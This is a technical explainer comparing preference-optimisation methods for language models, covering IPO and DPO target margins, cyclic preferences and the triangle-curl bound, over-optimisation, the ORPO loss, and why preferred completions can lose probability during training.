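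The table shows each method's target margin for two completions with β = 0.5. The DPO margin is the log-odds of winning divided by β. The IPO margin depends on μ, which here samples the two completions equally often, so half the time a completion is compared with itself and its win probability is ½. At a win rate of 75%, the better completion has an average win probability of 0.625 and the other 0.375. The difference of 0.25, divided by β, gives a margin of 0.5.

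| Win rate | DPO's optimal margin | Odds multiplied by | IPO's optimal margin | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.20 | 9 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 9.19 | 9,801 | 0.98 | 2.7 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 1.00 | 2.7 |

Raising β to 5 would divide every finite number in the two margin columns by ten, but DPO's margin for a unanimous preference would still be infinite.

Preference data usually look unanimous, even though raters rarely all agree. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first answer. If three raters label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it, which makes the observed win rate 100%. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so there the chosen answer's observed win rate is always 100%.

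RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels, but Azar and colleagues think it avoids the same problem because reward models underfit. Developers regularise them, which keeps their scores finite and the final policy near the reference model. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection, though Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can replace some of it.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) confirm this difference in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, proving that IPO's solution, unlike DPO's, still moves between the reference model and the single best answer as β changes, even with one label per pair. They also prove that the two methods share a limitation. If the reference model already matches raters' preferences on some prompts and is wrong on others, then under fairly mild assumptions no loss that depends only on margins can improve the second group without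 making the first worse. In IPO, this happens because the target is measured from the reference model, so a pair whose reference odds are already right gets the same push as one whose odds are badly wrong.

IPO's bounded target also has a drawback. If a pair has only one label, the target is 1/(2β) whether 55% of raters would agree with that label or all of them would. IPO can distinguish a narrow majority from a large one only if the same comparison, or a similar one from which the network generalises, also appears in the data with the opposite label. DPO also lacks information about the size of the majority when a pair has only one label.

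### The bandit experiments

The experiments in the IPO paper are bandit problems, with no language model or prompt, in which the policy chooses among a few actions. With two actions, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the preferred action a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.52 at β = 5. DPO gives it a probability of 1 in both cases.

Azar and colleagues then trained policies on three actions, a, b and c, for 18,000 steps, repeating each run with ten random seeds. The first dataset contained each pair once, with a beating b, b beating c and a beating c. DPO converged to always choosing a at every β they tried. IPO stayed near the uniform reference model when β was large. According to the formula for the best policy, IPO's probabilities for a, b and c at β = 0.5 should be 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15.

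Another dataset was meant to show the opposite case, in which an action c never wins. The paper reports that DPO drove c's probability to zero at every β, while under IPO the drop depended on β. But the dataset as printed contains only a beating b and b beating a, with no comparison involving c. Neither loss would then depend on c's probability, so the dataset is probably misprinted. The argument is still sound, because an action that has only lost has log-odds of minus infinity. It also applies widely, because when the space of completions is large, most completions in the data appear only once, and half of those lose.

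The last experiment used four actions with known win rates. The first three form a cycle, in which action 1 beats action 2 in 99% of comparisons, 2 beats 3 in 75% and 3 beats 1 in 75%. Action 4 beats each of the others in 75%. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured action 4 and DPO favoured action 1. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's result to the outsized influence of the 99% win rate.

That explanation is doubtful. If all pairs are equally common, the minimum of the DPO loss ranks actions by their average win rate, as IPO does, because setting the gradient to zero makes each action's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed ones. Action 4 has an average of 0.69 and action 1 an average of 0.50, so both methods should favour action 4. The reported difference must have another cause, perhaps uneven sampling of the pairs or unfinished training.

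These examples are good evidence for the claim about unanimous preferences, which the algebra already supports, but they can't show whether the problem matters for a language model trained for one or two passes over its data.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Azar and colleagues also object that the Bradley–Terry model rules out cycles. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. Pooling raters with different priorities can produce this. The log-odds of a 90% win rate are 2.20, so A's score would have to be 2.20 above B's, and B's 2.20 above C's. A's score would then be 4.39 above C's, but C's 90% win rate over A requires C's score to be 2.20 above A's.

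When all pairs are equally common, the reference model minimizes both the IPO and DPO losses. Each of the three completions wins 90% of the time against one rival and 10% against the other, so all three have the same average win rate and every IPO margin is zero. DPO has the same minimum because only equal implicit rewards match the equal averages.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) says IPO can model non-transitive preferences. This is true of the objective, which is defined for any set of win rates. But the trained policy assigns each completion a single probability, and these probabilities can't represent a cycle of preferences. Leaving the reference model unchanged is reasonable for such a cycle, since no completion is better than the others on average.

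Averages can also mislead when there is a clear winner. Let A beat both B and C 51% of the time, and let B beat C 99% of the time. With even sampling, B has the higher average win rate, 0.66 against A's 0.51, so both IPO and DPO favour B, although A beats every rival. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that any fixed choice of μ allows IPO to make this kind of mistake for some preferences. (The section "Who produced the completions" returns to the choice of μ, and to what happens when training repeats on the model's own samples.)

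### Triangle-curl: an error that a larger model can't remove

How far a set of preferences departs from the Bradley–Terry model is something one can measure. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, add up the log-odds around a triangle of completions:

log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C) + log-odds(C beats A)

If the log-odds are differences between scores, the sum is zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. For the 90% cycle, the sum is 3 × 2.20 = 6.59. Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl as the average square of this sum over random triples of completions. They prove that the triangle-curl is zero exactly when some set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the preferences.

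The triangle-curl can be positive without a cycle. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C 90% of the time. If A instead beats C 75% of the time, the ranking is still consistent, but the sum around the triangle is 1.10.

Wills and colleagues then compare DPO with an ideal predictor that can give every pair its own win probability. They prove that the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the ideal predictor's loss by at most the sum of two terms. The first reflects the network's limited capacity and shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The second is the triangle-curl divided by 24, which depends only on the preferences. If the win rates and the model's predictions all stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, the excess also has a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, so it can't vanish.

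For the 90% cycle, with three completions drawn evenly, the triangle-curl is 9.66, which gives an upper bound of 0.40 and a lower bound of about 0.016. The true excess is 0.25, which is what DPO loses by predicting 50% for comparisons whose real win rate is 90%. A larger network can't reduce this excess, because a network of any size assigns one log-ratio to each completion, and differences between log-ratios always sum to zero around a triangle. More capacity does help with the misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues studied, in which scores exist that fit the raters but the policy is too restricted to express them.

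The theory excludes unanimous preferences, because their log-odds are infinite, and its bounds apply to DPO's logistic loss. A similar test works for IPO, whose target for a pair depends on the win rate minus ½. For a perfect fit, these numbers must sum to zero around the triangle. Win rates of 75%, 75% and 100% pass this test. The Bradley–Terry pattern of 75%, 75% and 90% fails it, so IPO has some unavoidable error on individual pairs even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. This error is less of a concern because IPO aims for a high average win rate and can reach the best policy for that goal without predicting each comparison correctly.

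### Does the fixed target prevent over-optimisation?

Over-optimisation is a familiar problem in RLHF. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers levels off and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the usual curve, in which true reward at first grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declines. Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model to exploit, so one might hope they would avoid this problem.

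They don't. In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method with a loss that is flat once the margin is large enough. They used Reddit summarisation data, three sizes of the Pythia language model (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the results well:

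win rate = d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants a and b depend on the model and the method. Rafailov and colleagues report similar trends on the HH-RLHF dialogues and with Gemma 2, a more recent model with 2 billion parameters.

With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the first pass over the data, then got worse. The usual training statistics did not predict this decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate.

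IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence than the other two for the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately under all three losses.

Comparisons at equal β need care because β means something different in each loss. Rafailov and colleagues also write the IPO loss as (β · margin − 1)², which sets the target at 1/β, twice the value in the original IPO paper. IPO also does better on the curves of win rate against KL divergence, which avoid this problem.

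The evidence supports Azar and colleagues' prediction that a bounded target would hold the policy closer to the reference model, but not the stronger claim in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that IPO resolves DPO's over-optimisation. A bounded target stops the margin from growing endlessly, which is one cause of over-optimisation, but at least one other cause remains.

### What the target leaves free

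The other cause is that the loss covers so few completions. A target for the margin fixes only the odds of A against B. In the running example at β = 0.5, the IPO loss is zero when the three probabilities are 0.326, 0.180 and 0.494, and also when they are 0.0326, 0.0180 and 0.9494. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution if μ covers every completion the reference model can produce, but no real dataset comes close to that. They use an example much like this one to show that uniqueness fails without such coverage.

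Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a toy problem in which a small network produced a sequence by choosing one of three actions at each step. The data contained a single preference between two sequences. They first trained the network on the preferred sequence with SFT, then continued training with each of the three losses. All three, including IPO's, moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, and both sequences in the pair became less likely.

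Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the loss doesn't prevent such drift. With the target at 1/β, the IPO loss expands to

(β · margin − 1)² = 1 − 2β · margin + β² · margin²

The middle term rewards a larger margin, and the squared term restrains it. If the completions in each pair are fresh samples from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term is proportional, on average, to the gradient of the KL divergence, so IPO really does apply the penalty that RLHF uses. With a fixed dataset this is true only near the reference model. (For DPO the same expansion is an approximation around a margin of zero.)

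An example with four actions and a known reward illustrates the problem. At large β, the best policy is close to the reference model, and the squared term and the KL penalty push the policy in nearly the same direction. At small β, the best policy is further away and restraint matters more, but the agreement between the two drops quickly and can even become negative. The squared term, which is meant to restrain the policy, then pushes it further from the reference model.

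Their remedy gives more weight to pairs whose completions have become more likely under the current policy, and less to pairs whose completions have become less likely. A cap on the weights keeps a few pairs from dominating. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries with a weak constraint (β = 0.01). Ordinary DPO and most of the regularised variants they tried peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while the weighted version of DPO did not decline and had a much lower KL divergence. On HH-RLHF, the weighted version's replies won 74% of comparisons with the dataset's replies, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 71% for DPO. The derivation applies equally to IPO, but the reported experiments used only variants of DPO, so it is unclear how much the weights would improve a loss that already has a fixed target.

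The best distance from the reference model probably also depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* argues that, because the reward is learned from comparisons, the curve of true reward and its peak must both depend on the number of comparisons. One of the paper's two main questions is how to set the KL budget for a given number of comparisons. IPO's target depends on β but not on this number, so a developer who moves from 5,000 pairs to 500,000 may have to tune β again.

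## Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO): imitation and preference in one loss

ORPO is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred completion with an added penalty for the dispreferred one. In a pilot with OPT-350M, Hong and colleagues found that SFT on preferred completions also made the dispreferred ones more probable. They concluded that SFT is necessary because it teaches the model the domain and the format, but that nothing in it teaches the model to favor good completions over bad ones. ORPO therefore adds the penalty during SFT itself, starting from a raw language model.

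Repeating the pilot with ORPO, on the same model and data, raised the probability of the preferred replies about as much as SFT had, but lowered the probability of the dispreferred ones.

### Odds per token

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. ORPO applies this formula to an average over tokens instead of the probability of the whole completion. For a completion of m tokens,

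log P(y | x) = (1/m) · log π(y | x)

odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Every token in the 200-token answer from the first section has a probability of 0.8, so P is 0.8 and the odds are 4, although the probability of the whole answer is about 4 in 10²⁰.

Without the averaging, the odds would be pointless: 1 − p would be practically 1, and the odds would equal the probability.

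Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k to mean that the model is k times more likely to generate the completion than not to. This is true for a one-token completion. But *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) notes that the averaged quantity is not strictly a probability for longer completions. It is safer to treat the odds as a score that rises steeply once the model is confident about nearly every token.

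### The loss

The odds ratio of a preference pair is OR = odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x), and the ORPO loss is

L = average over pairs of [ −log P(y_w | x) − λ · log σ(log OR) ]

The first term is the SFT loss. The second is DPO's logistic loss with log OR in place of β · margin. It is 0.693 when the two completions have equal odds, 0.223 when the preferred one has four times the odds of the other, and approaches zero as the ratio grows.

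The weight λ sets how much the preference term counts. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2, so imitation dominated in all three. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* shows that the training library TRL uses the name "beta" for both λ and DPO's β, which makes them easy to confuse. A larger β holds a DPO policy closer to its reference model, whereas a larger λ pushes the preferred and rejected completions apart more strongly.

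### Two policies with the same margin

The table compares the starting point of the running example with two policies that make A four times as probable as B. Each completion is a single token, so P is its ordinary probability.

| | A | B | C | Imitation term | Odds ratio | Preference term | ORPO loss, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.609 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.71 |
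| A doubles | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.916 | 6.00 | 0.154 | 0.93 |
| A halves | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.875 | 2.303 | 4.33 | 0.208 | 2.32 |

DPO and IPO each give the last two policies equal losses (see "Why the preferred completion can become less probable"), but ORPO gives a much lower loss to the one in which A's probability doubles. It gives the other policy a higher loss than the starting model, even though that policy ranks A above B and the starting model doesn't. Nearly all of the difference between the two policies' losses comes from the imitation term, which depends only on A's probability. ORPO therefore penalises moving probability from A to C.

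The preference term contributes little to this. In the table, it differs by only 0.05 between the two trained policies, while the imitation term differs by 1.39. Gorbatovski and colleagues show that the preference term expands into several parts, including −log P(y_w | x), and suggest that a separate imitation term may be redundant. But the other parts largely cancel that one when both completions lose probability together.

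The protection the imitation term gives depends on λ. With λ above about 0.88, the policy in which A halves would have a lower loss than the starting model, because the improvement in the odds ratio would outweigh the increase in the imitation term. Hong and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Mistral on UltraFeedback with three values of λ. At 0.1, the preferred completions became more probable, but the dispreferred ones did not become less probable. At 0.5, the preferred completions gained probability and the dispreferred ones lost it. At 1.0, both lost probability while the gap between them widened.

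So at λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for their best-known models, ORPO didn't make bad answers less probable. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, the model trained with λ = 1.0 was worse at extraction, mathematics and reasoning, and better at roleplay and the humanities. Each setting was trained only once, and Hong and colleagues don't recommend a single value for every purpose.

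### The gradient

For one pair, a step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

∇ log P(y_w) + λ · δ · [ ∇ log P(y_w) / (1 − P(y_w)) − ∇ log P(y_l) / (1 − P(y_l)) ]

where δ = 1/(1 + OR).

The first term is the ordinary SFT step. The factor δ is close to 1 when the model strongly favours the dispreferred completion and close to 0 when it strongly favours the preferred one. DPO has a weight of the same form, but it depends on changes from the reference model, so all pairs start with equal weight. ORPO uses the model's current odds instead. In the running example, δ starts at 0.63 because the model favours B over A, and it would have started below 0.5 if the model had favoured A.

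The factors 1/(1 − P) grow as P rises, from 1.25 at P = 0.2 to 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. (Hong and colleagues write at one point that these factors amplify the gradient when P is low, but their formula gives the opposite.) Among dispreferred completions, this puts the most pressure on those to which the model assigns high probability. If the preferred completion has P = 0.6, the combined weight δ/(1 − P) on the dispreferred one is 1.25 when its P is 0.6, 0.32 when it is 0.3 and 0.04 when it is 0.05. The weight shrinks as the dispreferred completion becomes less likely, whereas it stays constant in the "unlikelihood" baseline that produced gibberish in the DPO experiments.

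For the preferred completion, the growth of 1/(1 − P) offsets most of the decline in δ. With the dispreferred completion held at P = 0.3, the combined weight on the preferred one falls only from 0.60 at P = 0.5 to 0.43 at P = 0.99.

With λ = 0.1, ORPO's preference term is a small correction to SFT. If the raw scores in the running example can move independently, the first SFT step on A changes the scores of A, B and C in the proportions +0.80, −0.30 and −0.50. The first ORPO step changes them in the proportions +0.88, −0.39 and −0.49. ORPO therefore pushes B down about 30% more than SFT does, and C almost the same amount.

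### Odds or plain probabilities

Hong and colleagues argue that using the plain ratio P(y_w)/P(y_l) inside the logistic loss, instead of the odds ratio, would suppress the dispreferred completion too much. Suppose the preferred completion has P = 0.8 and training has to reduce the preference loss to about 0.05, which requires a value of 3 inside σ. With the odds ratio, the dispreferred completion's P has to fall to 0.17. With the plain ratio, it has to fall to 0.04, or to about 2 in 10 million if the log of the ratio is multiplied by β = 0.2.

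"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" argues that DPO can use a strong contrast between good and bad answers because SFT has already adapted the model to the domain. An ORPO model is still learning the domain, and a strong contrast could suppress the many tokens in bad answers that good answers also need.

They support this with a simulation and a training run. In the simulation, they drew 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared the spread of the two measures. For such draws, the log odds ratio has a standard deviation of about 2.6, compared with 1.4 for the log of the plain probability ratio and 0.28 after multiplying that log by 0.2. In the training run, on UltraFeedback with identical settings, using the plain ratio quickly pushed the average log-probability of dispreferred tokens below −4, a probability of under 2% per token. With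 the odds ratio, this happened only once the model had begun to overfit.

Some of this is just a matter of scale, since a larger multiplier would widen the spread of the plain ratio too. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, make the connection precise. When the two completions have similar probabilities, ORPO's preference term is close to

−log σ( [log P(y_w) − log P(y_l)] / (1 − P(y_l)) )

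This is DPO with per-token averages, no reference model, and a β of 1/(1 − P(y_l)) that varies from pair to pair. If the dispreferred completion is improbable, that β is close to 1, and odds and plain probabilities nearly coincide. They differ for completions that the model finds easy to predict:

| P of the preferred completion | P of the dispreferred completion | Log of the plain ratio | Log of the odds ratio |
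|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 1.52 |

It is doubtful that using odds instead of plain probabilities matters in practice. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) also combines an imitation term with a preference term, but uses plain probabilities. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, trained Gemma-7B on two small preference datasets and Mistral-7B on one of them, then had a language model compare the answers with GPT-4's. ORPO won 27.4%, 28.2% and 28.0% of the comparisons and CPO won 28.9%, 29.2% and 31.0%, with standard errors of about 1.6 points. They didn't tune each method separately on these models, so the results are weak evidence about which method is better when well tuned, but they show no advantage for odds.

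### What the imitation term does in place of a reference model

ORPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. For a single pair, the loss keeps falling until the preferred completion has a probability of 1, so the length of training matters as much as it does in SFT. Alfano and colleagues say the imitation term substitutes for a reference model because it keeps the policy near the completions in the dataset.

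That makes ORPO more dependent than DPO on the quality of the preferred completions. If both completions in a pair open with the same clumsy sentence, its tokens cancel out of DPO's gradient, but ORPO's imitation term makes the sentence more probable.

Imitation also helps when labels are wrong. When a label is flipped, DPO makes a good completion less likely, whereas SFT on the same pair only copies a worse one. Alfano and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that could already walk and had to learn to walk without using one leg. The data were 1,280 pairs of recorded runs, and each figure below is the average reward of 25 trained agents.

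| | No added label noise | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the preferred runs | 3,287 | 2,049 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 1,953 |
| DPO after SFT | 3,528 | 1,519 |

DPO did better than ORPO with the original labels but worse with the noisy ones. SFT alone did about as well as ORPO with both sets of labels, so ORPO's robustness seems to come from imitation, and its preference term added little on this task.

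### What a single stage saves

DPO needs four forward passes for each pair, one for each log-probability in its margin. ORPO needs only two, as Hong and colleagues point out, and it keeps only one model in memory.

ORPO's saving in total computation is smaller, about a quarter per pair. Both methods also need a backward pass for each completion to compute the gradient, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. The memory saving disappears if a developer stores DPO's reference log-probabilities before training.

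ORPO also removes the need for a separate SFT run with its own dataset and settings, but this doesn't guarantee less training. In most of their experiments, Hong and colleagues ran ORPO for up to ten passes over the data, compared with one pass of SFT and up to three of DPO. Using a single stage may also reduce quality, since Gorbatovski and colleagues got better results from ORPO's preference term after a separate SFT stage (see "What separates the objectives when they are tuned alike").

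### The 2024 experiments

Hong and colleagues trained the raw versions of Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Llama-2 (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) on UltraFeedback. They evaluated them with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 or a variant of it compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, which is the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 in version 1.0 and GPT-4 in version 2.0. These models are all obsolete now, but the results established ORPO's reputation.

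| | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT | 48.4% | 0.11% |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.6% | 0.78% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.35% |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B (Meta's own RLHF model) | 71.3% | 4.96% |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B (Meta's own RLHF model) | 81.1% | 7.70% |
| Llama-2 7B, ORPO | 81.3% | 9.44% |
| Zephyr-β (Mistral 7B, SFT then DPO) | 90.6% | 10.99% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.9% | 11.33% |
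| Mistral 7B, ORPO on cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.20% |

ORPO scores eight times as high as DPO in the Phi-2 rows for AlpacaEval 2.0, but the DPO baseline was weak. The SFT model that DPO started from and used as its reference scored only 0.11%, which means it almost never beat GPT-4. The DPO settings were also questionable. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the default in the original DPO experiments, and the loss on held-out data usually began to rise by the third pass. The comparison shows that ORPO can train Phi-2 well in one stage where this particular two-stage recipe failed, but not how ORPO compares with a competent DPO run.

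The table has no DPO row for Llama-2 because Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the outputs of the DPO-trained model. They couldn't evaluate the SFT model's outputs either, so training had already failed before DPO began. They nevertheless count this failure in ORPO's favour, as a sign that ORPO adapts a raw model quickly from limited data.

Zephyr-β is a better comparison, because another team had successfully trained it from the same base model with SFT and DPO. ORPO scores 0.34 points higher than Zephyr-β on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the ordinary data and 1.21 points higher with the cleaned data, but each score has a standard error of about one point. Zephyr-β was also trained on an extra dataset of conversations during SFT. It is fair to conclude that ORPO matched a good DPO model with a simpler procedure and less data.

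The most controlled comparison used three small OPT models, with a reward model as the judge. The table gives ORPO's win rate against DPO.

| | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO also won at least 65% of comparisons with PPO at every size, though PPO had trained against a smaller reward model than the one that judged the results. Hong and colleagues see a trend in favour of ORPO as models grow, but three sizes, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, are weak evidence for it. Their other support is the Phi-2 comparison.

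They also measured how varied the answers were by sampling five answers to each of 160 prompts and comparing their embeddings by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. For Phi-2, answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after DPO, while answers to different prompts averaged 0.52 and 0.60, respectively. ORPO's answers thus varied less for a given prompt and were more specific to it. One would expect a more concentrated distribution from a loss that keeps rewarding the probability of the preferred answer and has no reference model to restrain it. Llama-2 showed the same pattern, but its DPO figures come from the model whose outputs were unusable on AlpacaEval, so they are weak evidence about DPO.

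## Why the preferred completion can become less probable

During DPO training, the preferred completions often lose probability even as the loss falls and the margin grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Probabilities sum to one, so other completions must gain whatever probability the pair loses, and the DPO loss does not depend on which ones gain it. These may be harmless rewordings of the preferred answer or completions that mean the opposite.

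### Margin, ranking and probability

The margin can grow without the preferred completion becoming more probable than the dispreferred one, or more probable than it was before training. In the running example, all four policies below have a larger margin than the starting model (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), but they differ in these other two respects.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Margin | Is A more probable than B? | Is A more probable than before? |
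|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 1.79 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.10, 0.025, 0.875 | 1.79 | Yes | No |
| 0.24, 0.28, 0.48 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| 0.09, 0.11, 0.80 | 0.20 | No | No |

Under the first two policies, the odds of A against B have gone from 2:3 to 4:1, so both have a margin of ln 6. At β = 0.1, each has a DPO loss of 0.608 and an IPO loss of 10.3. Changing β can't separate them, because both losses depend on the policy only through the margin. (ORPO does separate them, through its imitation term.)

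### Why DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred completion at least as much probability as the dispreferred one. They measured it on the AlpacaFarm preference dataset for four well-known open models, some trained with DPO and some with RLHF. The models scored between 40% and 42%, below the 50% expected by chance.

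This is partly because preferred answers are usually longer, which lowers their probability. Dividing log-probabilities by the number of tokens raised accuracy to 53% or 54%, which is still poor.

The best policy for DPO or RLHF would rank pairs much more accurately. Its margin for each pair is the log-odds of winning divided by β. Chen, Malladi and colleagues used this to calculate the ranking accuracy that each of the four models would have after perfect training on the true preferences. That accuracy depends on β, but the median was between 93% and 99% without length normalisation.

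Real models fall short because a wrong ranking in the reference model can take a very large margin to reverse. Let c be the lead of the dispreferred completion under the reference model:

c = log π_ref(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)

The preferred completion becomes as probable as the rejected one only when the margin reaches c, where the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, and the table shows how low the loss must fall at β = 0.1 for the two completions to be equally probable.

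| Lead of the dispreferred completion, c | Loss at which the two draw level | Weight of the pair in the gradient at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (the running example) | 0.673 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

For two 200-token answers, a lead of 50 takes an average difference of only 0.25 per token. By the time the ranking is about to change, the pair has almost no influence on training. IPO has a stricter limit. Its target margin at β = 0.1 is 5, so a pair with c above 5 stays in the wrong order even when its loss is zero.

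Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. When the Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from larger margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

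Chen, Malladi and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is badly suited to producing high ranking accuracy. But by their own calculation, the optimum of that objective ranks nearly every pair correctly, so accuracy is low partly because training stops long before the optimum. There are good reasons to stop early. In the Pythia runs, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own answers rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept improving. Users never ask the model to choose between the two answers in the dataset, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

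### How shared parameters can lower A

If the tokens' raw scores were independent, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, so A could never become less probable. But the scores in a language model aren't independent. The network turns the prompt into a hidden state h, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, and each token has an output vector of the same length. A token's score is the inner product of its output vector and h, so any change in h changes the scores of all tokens.

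Two dimensions are enough to show the consequences. Let the output vectors be (1, 0) for A, (2, −1) for B and (0, 2) for C. The hidden state starts at (0, 0), and fixed offsets added to the scores give the usual starting probabilities. Only h changes during training. The direction in which A gains on B fastest is the difference between their output vectors:

A − B = (1, 0) − (2, −1) = (−1, 1)

Moving h by (−1, 1) changes A's score by −1, B's by −3 and C's by +2. The table shows the result for steps of different sizes.

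| Step along A − B | A | B | C | Margin | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.602 | 0.2 | 0.683 |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.043 | 0.878 | 1 | 0.644 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.977 | 2 | 0.598 |

The loss improves at every step and A becomes more probable than B, but A loses nine tenths of its probability. A smaller learning rate wouldn't prevent this, because A's probability starts to fall immediately.

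There are two reasons for the fall. A and B have similar output vectors, so a move away from B is also a move away from A. C's output vector happens to point in the direction of the move. Razin and colleagues derive a general formula for one pair of single-token answers, in which both reasons appear as negative terms. If training can change both the hidden state and the output vectors, then log π(A) changes at a rate proportional to

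(1 − p_A)|A|² + p_B|B|² + (1 − p_A + p_B)|h|² − (1 − p_A + p_B)(A · B) − sum over other tokens z of p_z · z · (A − B)

where p stands for a token's current probability and A, B and z for output vectors. At the start of the example, this is 0.8 + 1.5 + 0 − 2.2 − 1.0 = −0.9. The size of h matters too. If h is fixed and only the output vectors can change, the |h|² term is the only one left. It can't be negative, so A can't fall.

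The same analysis shows that the tokens that gain most are those whose output vectors align best with A − B. Output vectors partly encode meaning, so much of the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. In the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B, the difference has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Moving the hidden state along this difference therefore does little to make the answer more like "No".

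### Experiments with one prompt and one-token answers

Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that give a statement and ask whether the model would say it. They first fine-tuned three models on one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one random prompt with one pair of answers. They repeated this ten times per pair with different prompts and discarded any run in which the loss rose.

| Model | Pair | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
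|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", then other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes" or "Yeah" in a few runs |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
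| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" or "Never" in single runs |

"Other spellings" are variants in lower case, in capitals or with a leading space, which the model treats as separate tokens.

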